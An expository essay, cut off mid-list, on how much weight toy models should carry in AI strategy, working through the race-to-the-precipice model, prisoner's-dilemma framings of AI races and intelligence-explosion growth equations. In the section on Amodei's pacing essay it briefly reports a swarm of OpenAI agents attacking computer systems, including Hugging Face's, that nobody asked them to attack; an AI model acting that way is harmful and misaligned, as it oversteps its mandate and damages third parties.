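# How much weight toy models should carry in AI strategy and prioritization

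## Toy models and what it means to give one weight

A toy model is a deliberately simple mathematical model that keeps a few factors of a process and leaves out the rest. Physicists, biologists and economists often use them, as do people who work on AI strategy (what governments, AI companies and funders should do about advancing AI) and prioritization (where their money and effort should go first). Two kinds recur in AI strategy and prioritization. One describes a race between AI developers who can skimp on safety to get ahead, and the other describes AI research that speeds up as AI does more of it. Writers have used these models to argue for slowing AI, coordination between developers, disclosure rules and particular budgets.

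Both sides of the dispute over toy models agree that the models are false in detail. They disagree about how much such a model should count when someone has to settle on a probability or spend money. Following the dispute requires a few terms and one formula, and the terms are easiest to learn from an example outside AI.

### Two sellers on a beach

Two ice cream sellers work a beach 400 metres long. They charge the same price, and the bathers, who are spread evenly along the beach, each buy one ice cream from the nearer cart. The carts start at the 100-metre and 300-metre marks, so each seller serves half the bathers. If the first seller moves to the 150-metre mark, the point halfway between the carts shifts from 200 metres to 225, and she gains 25 metres of beach. Her rival has the same reason to move inward. They stop moving when both carts are side by side at the 200-metre mark, because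 a seller who moves ten metres away from there loses five metres of beach.

That resting point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Here, each seller still serves half the beach, but the average bather now walks 100 metres instead of 50.

The example is based on a 1929 paper by the economist Harold Hotelling. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann 2016) describes toy models as strongly idealized models of real phenomena that contain very few causes, and the beach model fits that description. Idealization can mean omitting things or distorting them, and the beach model does both. It omits factors such as the weather and the quality of the ice cream, and it assumes that people lie at even intervals, which no real crowd does.

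If the sellers can choose their prices too, each bather compares price plus the bother of walking. The modeller has to pick a parameter, a number that goes into an equation, to represent how much bathers mind the walk. Call this number c. The modeller also has to pick the equation's shape, or functional form. If the bother of walking x metres is cx, the second hundred metres are as tiresome as the first, but if it is cx², they are three times as tiresome.

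*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) works through both versions and shows that the shape matters a great deal. With cx, two sellers at equal distances from the centre have no stable pair of prices once they stand inside the quarter marks. At the only prices that might have been stable, either seller would earn more by cutting its price far enough to take every customer on the beach. With cx², stable prices exist wherever the sellers stand, and each seller earns more by moving away from the other, so they end up at opposite ends. Doubling c in this version doubles prices and profits but doesn't move the sellers. They moved apart because the model's structure changed, and no value of c would have had that effect.

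How far to trust such a result also depends on whether the toy model sits inside a well-confirmed theory. A model of the Sun and a single planet leaves out every other body in the solar system, but it is based on Newton's mechanics, so physicists know roughly how much error the omissions introduce. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is not based on a theory of that kind. Agents of two colours start at random on a grid, and each moves to an empty spot nearby if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid has separated into blocks, although no agent requires more than that share. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some models without such a theory are best read as showing how something could possibly come about, not how it did come about in a place such as Chicago. The AI models are closer to Schelling's than to the planetary model, since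 nobody has a theory of AI development as well confirmed as Newton's mechanics.

### What toy models compete with

Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured series with little or no account of its causes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the time horizon of leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026) reports that in its original data the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that trend continues, a two-hour horizon becomes about six and a half hours a year later. The forecaster has to choose a functional form, here an exponential, but needs no view on why the series grows. The series also depends on some judgement, and METR notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks the test includes.

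A large calibrated simulation has many interacting parts, and its builders base the parameters on evidence where they can. Epoch AI, a research group, built *GATE* (2025) to simulate the economic effects of AI automation. Its first module calculates how much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, results from investment. The second calculates the share of work that AI can do with that compute, and the third calculates the resulting economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change the parameters and turn on optional components, such as investors' uncertainty about how much compute automation will need.

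Reutlinger and colleagues point out that simplicity and idealization are separate scales, so a model can be complicated and still heavily idealized. In *GATE*, for example, one benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, data never runs short, and productivity outside AI does not grow. There is also no sharp line between toy models and other models. The AI Futures Model, a detailed forecasting model of how AI might automate its own development, has 33 parameters. People could reasonably disagree about whether the simplified version in METR (2026), which has eight, is a toy.

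Expert judgement means asking people for their views without building an explicit model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one round of a standing panel, in which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave their views on when artificial general intelligence might arrive and how AI will affect society by 2040. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also collected forecasts about the US economy. These sources overlap in practice, since the Institute also asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizons, and any panellist may have had a toy model in mind when answering.

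Macroeconomists have used this mixture for decades, and some assign each kind of model a different purpose. Blanchard (2018) wanted five kinds of general equilibrium model, with toy models and forecasting models as separate classes. Vines (2024), in *Toy Models, Structural Models and Empirically Detailed Models*, repeats Blanchard's description of a toy model as a quick first pass at a question, which may come before or after a more elaborate model. Vines observes that builders of toy models want simple intuition while builders of detailed empirical models want a thorough account of the data, and that these aims can conflict.

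### Weight as a number

The formula for weight comes from the study of catastrophic risk. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a reader should not simply adopt that figure, because it holds only on condition that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The laws of probability then give

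P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where the upright bar means "given" and ¬A means that the argument is unsound. With w for P(A), the same equation in words is

P = w × (the model's answer) + (1 − w) × (the estimate if the model is unsound)

The number w is the model's weight, which ranges from 0, where the reader ignores the model, to 1, where the reader follows it entirely. As an illustration, Ord and colleagues supposed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it was. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

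A made-up example with rounder numbers shows where such a total comes from. A model gives a 1 in 10,000 probability of some disaster, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is unsound, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The total probability is then P = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 1 in 1,700. Roughly five-sixths of that comes from the second term, which covers the case where the model is unsound. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

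| What changes | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,700 |
| The model's answer falls to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The chance that the model is unsound falls to 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| The risk if the model is unsound falls to 0.1% | 1 in 6,900 |
| The risk if the model is unsound rises to 10% | 1 in 200 |

Making the model's estimate of the risk a hundred times lower barely changes the overall probability. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the general point that an argument with a 99 per cent chance of being sound can lower a probability by a factor of 100 at most. At 95 per cent the limit is a factor of 20, so here the probability could fall from 1 in 100 to no lower than 1 in 2,000.

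Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly changes a report's figure when it is mid-range, such as 10 per cent. But a toy model's chance of error is seldom small. Suppose a model's answer is 60 per cent, the estimate without it is 20 per cent, and w is 0.3. The combined estimate is 32 per cent, much nearer to the second figure than to the model's. The second figure has to come from somewhere else, such as a trend, a panel of experts or another model, so deciding how much weight to give a toy model also involves deciding what would replace it.

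Ord and colleagues split soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the particular model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. In the simplest case, w is the product of the three probabilities, so values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99 would give a w of about 0.45. Toy models do well on calculation because a reader can check a page of algebra by hand. By contrast, one safety analysis for a particle collider needed around 30 steps. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere, far more than the risk the analysis was meant to rule out.

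The weak part of a toy model is usually the choice of what to leave out. In the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

### Direction, size and allocation

In that split, w is the probability that the model is adequate. It can't be the probability that the model is true, because a toy model has no chance of being true and w would always be zero. Ord and colleagues count a model as adequate if it predicts the relevant features of the system at the precision the question requires. A climate model that is good enough for global temperature may be useless for local rainfall, so a model needs a separate weight for each question it is used to answer.

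Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, develops this into a general account, in which a model is adequate only for a particular purpose, when certain users apply it with a certain method in certain circumstances. Suppose forecasters have used a storm surge model to predict reliably whether the sea will pass a danger mark in the next 48 hours. That record is evidence that the model can do the same job in a similar climate, but it might be weak evidence that the model can do another job. Climate scientists already work this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a conference paper, describes how they gave less weight, or none, to some models in CMIP6, a large international set of climate models, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

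Questions in AI strategy can be about direction, size or allocation, and the beach example shows the difference. Suppose a town council is considering painting fixed pitches at the 100-metre and 300-metre marks. It might first ask about direction, or whether the sellers will drift together or apart if left alone. It might then ask about size, or how much walking the pitches would save. In the simple model they save 50 metres per bather, but this assumes that bathers are evenly spaced. If most people lie near the middle, the pitches could even make the average walk longer. Finally, the council might ask about allocation, or how to divide its money between a warden to enforce the pitches and, say, another lifeguard. To decide, it needs to know what an extra pound would achieve in each use. The beach model doesn't include lifeguards, so at best it covers only the warden.

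So a council could reasonably give the model a fair weight on direction, less on size and almost none on allocation. Similarly, a model of racing AI developers might be a decent guide to whether more rivals reduce safety but a poor guide to how much. *It's not a game* offers some philosophical support for this uneven trust. It defends simple models as accurate representations, provided that users interpret them properly, and argues that they differ from complex models by trading precision for generality. But a toy model can also be unreliable on direction. D'Aspremont and his co-authors overturned the beach model's prediction about direction using assumptions no stranger than the original ones.

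The formula is a theorem for probabilities and carries over to the expected size of an effect, but it is only a rule of thumb for budgets. If the model supports putting all the money into one project and the other evidence supports putting it all into another, splitting the money in proportion to w may leave both projects half-finished and worth nothing.

### Three views of how much weight

Some people think toy models should help set budgets and policy despite their simplicity. Others would use them only to suggest hypotheses, which must then be tested against other evidence. Still others think measured trends and expert judgement should carry more weight than toy models.

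## The race-to-the-precipice model and its use in AI strategy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out an early model of a race between AI developers, and people still cite it. The model takes only three numbers and an assumption about what the developers know.

### How the race works

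In the model, n teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

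Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, and the most skilled possible team leads the least skilled by µ points. So µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is close to zero, a team can win only by being more reckless than the others.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

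"Racing to the Precipice" then solves for the Nash equilibrium in safety levels. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities, and the paper covers three cases.

**No information.** Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains the team εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

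se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case where teams don't know their own capability. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there.

**Private information.** If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. By the same balancing of gain and cost, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the overall risk depends on how capable the winner is likely to be. Averaged over all possible winners, the probability of disaster is

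1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if it is not

**Public information.** If everyone knows every capability, the important quantity is the lead, ∆, that the best team has over the second best. Say the leader's safety is s. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − ∆, and its win would then be worth about s − ∆. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = ∆/e. If the leader were any more careful than that, the runner-up would jump ahead, so the leader stops there, or at complete safety if its lead is e or more. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is

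1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if it is not

### Two teams, worked through

With two teams, µ = 1.5, full enmity (e = 1) and no information, safety is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach such a point gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. If both teams start at complete safety, each does best by dropping to about 0.90. Once both are there, the best choice is about 0.84, then 0.81, and the steps get smaller as the teams approach 0.75. Both teams end up worse off, because each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 at complete safety, where it had an even chance of a safe win, to 0.375 at a safety level of 0.75.

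With private information, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1.5, which is 1 on average, so its average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is 0.5, but the cap brings average safety slightly below that, so the risk is about 52 per cent.

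Halving the enmity lowers the risks and makes private information, instead of public information, the most dangerous case. With no information, both teams now take every precaution. With private information, the winner's average safety rises to two-thirds, so the risk is 33 per cent. With public information, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and the risk falls to 30 per cent. The table gives some other values.

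| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

When µ doubles to 3, private information is again the safer option at both levels of enmity. So someone deciding whether AI companies should publish their progress or keep it private would need to know both µ and e, and they couldn't look up either one. µ is a ratio between a company's skill and its precautions, which have no common unit.

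### What the assumptions nearly guarantee

Armstrong and colleagues describe several of their results as intuitive. Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three cases, and so does a higher µ. Both results follow almost directly from the set-up. Enmity is what makes winning better than losing, so at e = 0 no team has a reason to reduce safety. When µ is high, skill is worth many points while recklessness is worth at most one, so recklessness seldom decides the race. The model and common sense shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence for these results, because the modellers built the common sense into the model.

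The effect of extra teams is less obvious. In the no-information case, a cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But with more rivals the team wins less often, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. This is a reason to expect crowded races to be more dangerous, and it is easy to miss without the algebra. More teams also always mean more danger when information is public. When information is private, more teams can reduce the danger. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

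The most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When µ is large, private information is also safer than public information. The paper's explanation is that, with private information, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, the leader is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

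These surprising results are what a reader could learn from the model, but they also depend most on its details. For example, each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once. A real company might become much more careful if it learned that its next system was dangerous, and then knowing its own capability would protect everyone. The model can't represent this because a team's capability affects only who finishes first, not how bad a disaster would be.

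### From equations to advice

Armstrong and colleagues drew practical advice from each result. Because the technology largely determines µ, they thought people could do little about it except steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They thought enmity was easier to change, and suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Teams that coordinated in these ways might also agree to be safer than they would be at the Nash equilibrium. They also recommended encouraging groups to merge to reduce the number of competitors. Splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

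"Racing to the Precipice" advises teams to share more information where µ and enmity are low, and to keep their knowledge private where either is higher. It also notes that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Whether openness helps depends on how much the teams already know, as the worked example shows. Suppose two teams start with no information and full enmity, then share their discoveries. If that halves their enmity but makes their capabilities public, the risk rises from 25 to 30 per cent. If they had started with private information, the same exchange would have lowered the risk from 50 to 30 per cent.

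The advice to merge looks more robust. At full enmity with private information and µ = 1.5, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 75 to 50 per cent. But the model includes no drawbacks to merging, such as the danger that a single developer might misuse its power. It also leaves out money, so it can't show whether a funder should spend the next million on bringing teams together or on technical safety research.

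### Where the model turns up later

The model's influence is clearest in academic work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call it foundational and build on it to argue that a halt to superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite it as one of several works arguing that developers in a race give up some safety for speed. But the 2013 paper assumes this trade-off by writing it into the score c − s, so the citation shows only that other people have found the assumption reasonable.

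Research agendas give models a modest role. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* separates work that clarifies problems from work that identifies options and work that recommends priorities. It puts models in the first group, alongside history and theory, as sources of "indirect guidance", whereas the 2013 paper gives specific advice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four sources of catastrophe: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. The only disaster in the race model is an AI that goes wrong because its builders skimped on safety. Even a planner who fully trusted the model on that risk would need other evidence for the remaining three.

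Two company commitments resemble the paper's advice more closely. The first is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a late race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without time for adequate precautions. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

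In the model's terms, this clause is a promise to merge when the race is at its most dangerous. But the charter cites no model or research paper, and people worried about races between developers of dangerous technology long before 2013, so the evidence shows only that the charter and the model share an idea. The clause also fits the model badly in one respect. OpenAI could act on it only if it knew how close a rival was to success, and in the model, that kind of knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

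The later history of the clause has little to do with game theory. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding about OpenAI's restructuring, requires the restructured company to keep publishing the charter. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign that followed the restructuring, lists the promise to stop and assist among the commitments that survived. In April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the statement does not mention stepping aside for another project, though OpenAI does expect to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais also notes that the company now describes itself as a much larger force in the world than a few years ago.

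The second commitment comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It doesn't mean halting the training of models. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
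2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

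Much of this matches the 2013 paper. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and the second step is an agreement to move away from the equilibrium. But he says two recent events changed his mind. AI had started to speed up its own development from about the summer of 2026, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. A race model doesn't explain that change of view, since the incentive to cut corners existed in 2023 too. Nolan describes another source of pressure, the public resignation earlier that week of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence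 and gambling with people's lives.

So the essay records a real decision and a shared idea, but gives no sign that the model connected them. Amodei's account of competition also differs from the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, safety can attract talent, and talent raises capability. In the 2013 model, safety only lowers a team's score. No choice of µ or e makes caution an advantage in the race, so capturing this effect would require changing the model's functional form.

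The first step also has no counterpart in the model, where every team can work out how careful the others will be and so none needs an evaluator. The information that does harm in the model is about capability, whereas the evaluators would mainly report on safety. The paper's warning about information is therefore not a good argument against them.

### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

Many people picture AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, which is simpler than the 2013 model. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. An unsigned article, *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), reports that Amodei compared the game to his decision not to release Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2022. The comparison describes what Anthropic gave up by holding back in a market that rewarded risk-taking. The game's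 logic can hardly have motivated the decision, since a player who followed it would have released the model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to set out a view they reject, that a powerful state serves its own interests by rushing to build AGI before its competitors. They trace the view to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would let one state dominate the others, it matters greatly which state that is, and some rival is racing or soon will be. The view has reached government. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. The table below is the philosophers' reconstruction of the view, and they don't suggest that the commission used one. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

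| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

The prisoner's dilemma is a harsher picture than the 2013 model. In the earlier two-team example, with full enmity and no information, if one team cuts its safety to 0.5, the other team's best reply is about 0.67. It is more careful than its rival because a win at low safety isn't worth much. The teams therefore stop cutting safety at 0.75. The prisoner's dilemma has no such limit, since each side has only two choices and racing is always the better one.

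Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make three main objections to racing. First, it raises several separate risks of catastrophe, including losing control of AGI, someone misusing it, and a preventive war by a state that fears domination. Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions would address only the loss of control, and a race leaves less time for slow political work on the other risks. Second, winning may bring less than it seems to, because domination may require a large lead, which would be hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. Third, a state can influence whether its rival races, through cooperation or perhaps deterrence.

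To reflect the extra risks, they lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 1 is better than 0. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers in their tables, only on their order. The order is enough for the basic argument. If the 4 were 400, each state would still race, for the same reason.

Changing how a state ranks the outcomes changes the game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction may be worse for a state than a rival's domination. If racing against a racing rival risks extinction, its payoff could fall below 0, and a state facing a determined racer would then do better to hold back. Roussel and colleagues, who allow uncontrolled AI to be worse for a state than defeat, find conditions in which both states prefer to pause. The ranking can also differ in the other direction. In the experimental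 game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players do better in a single round than two safe players, and the dilemma appears only when one counts the risk of disaster that builds up over the whole race. These games rank the outcomes differently, so even a ranking needs evidence from outside the game.

The third objection also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. Suppose B will certainly race if A races, and will hold back with probability p if A holds back. In the original table, A's expected payoff is 2 from racing and 3p from holding back, so A should hold back if p is above two-thirds. With the revised payoff of 1 when both race, p only has to be above one-third. The payoffs are in the same order in both tables, but A needs only half as much influence over B in the second. Anyone arguing for restraint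 on these grounds has to estimate p and defend the sizes of the payoffs.

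## Growth-explosion models and their use in AI strategy

The second family of toy models leaves rivalry out and describes how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. The simplest growth-explosion model is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A rises. On the right, k sets the pace, and p, the feedback exponent, determines how strongly A affects its own rise. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p − 1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1 and stays constant if p is 1, which is ordinary exponential growth. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling of A takes less time than the last.

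Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long A takes to reach various multiples of its starting level if the first doubling takes a year.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | 4 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 2.4 years | 11 years | 75 years |
| 1 | equally long | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
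| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

In the bottom row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. The modeled quantity therefore becomes infinite in finite time, which is called a mathematical singularity. The equation has a singularity for every value of p above 1, although at p = 1.01 it would come after about 145 years.

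"Slowing" growth can still be impressive. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that A rises linearly with time when p = 0 and with the square of time when p = 0.5. In the second case, A gains more every year even though its percentage growth keeps falling.

### Putting researchers into the equation

Economists use a version that includes the people who do the research. It comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones and is known as the semi-endogenous growth model:

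dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ represents duplicated effort. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ = 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41 per cent because researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If β = 1, a tenfold rise in A cuts its growth rate to a tenth for the same number of researchers.

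With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. To keep A growing at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. That happens when the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of L. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If r = 0.5, for example, a research workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year keeps technology growing by 2 per cent a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern, needing ever more research to keep up the same rate of progress.

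Now suppose AI does all the research. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where c is another constant. The feedback exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or in other words when r is above 1. Ideas get harder to find just as quickly as before, but progress now supplies more researchers. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, a fixed human workforce gives p = 0.4 and AI researchers give p = 1.2.

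In this version A measures efficiency, so, as Ord points out, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He sees this as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### From Good to the 2023 review

The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the equations used to model it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object to his certainty because, even if AI does all the research, ideas may get harder to find so quickly that progress fades.

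Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described the feedback loop with two equations. In the first, spending on computers adds artificial researchers to the computer science community. In the second, computing power per dollar, which was then doubling about every four years, improves faster as that community grows. If annual spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the combined community of human and artificial researchers becomes infinite in the model after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it still does so after about 21.5 years.

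*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) applies a similar loop to people, in which a larger population has more ideas and better technology supports a larger population. The model predicts that over most of history the population's growth rate was proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2, and Kremer's tests supported this. But the loop broke around 1900, when population growth stopped keeping up with technology. The AI version could break in a similar way if better software stopped producing proportionally more useful research.

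Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied growth models to AI in a 2017 paper, which Cunningham and colleagues count among the founding works of this literature. They found conditions under which automated research would speed up growth or produce a singularity. They also showed how a few essential tasks that are hard to improve could hold growth back when AI does nearly everything else.

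Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for the economy as a whole. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. They found that standard growth models consistently predict this once AI can replace people at most or all tasks.

Growth can become explosive at a lower r in an economy than in software, because an economy reinvests its output in machines and AI workers as well as in research. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate of about 0.32 for r in the US economy. In their model, growth still explodes if doubling the machines and AI workers, with no change in technology, multiplies output by more than about 1.6. In another of their models, which leaves out research, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows explosively if an AI worker costs about $15,000 to build.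 The cost of building one depends on how much computing the human brain does. With the higher estimates they cite, explosive growth looked unlikely at the prices of the time.

Although the models agreed, Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth this century only about even odds, given near-complete automation. They found several counterarguments credible, including regulation and shortages of things that investment can't quickly produce. They also warned that predicting such growth means "extrapolating economic models beyond their empirically validated domains".

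Their estimate can be read as a rough weight. Suppose the models alone implied a 95 per cent chance, and someone who ignored them would say 10 per cent. Even odds then correspond to a w of about 0.47. Both inputs are made up, but the example shows that someone can take these models seriously and still end up far from the models' answer. The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them treat labour as a main driver of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu mention rival accounts of economic history that give institutions the primary role.

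### The 17-month calculation

The most prominent recent use of these equations is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

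The paper is mainly about a software-driven intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI software, without more hardware. To estimate how fast this might happen, Chan and colleagues assume full automation of AI research and work through four steps:

1. They average earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference, λ − β, is 0.39, so p is 1.39.
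2. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 0.76 times as long.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times.
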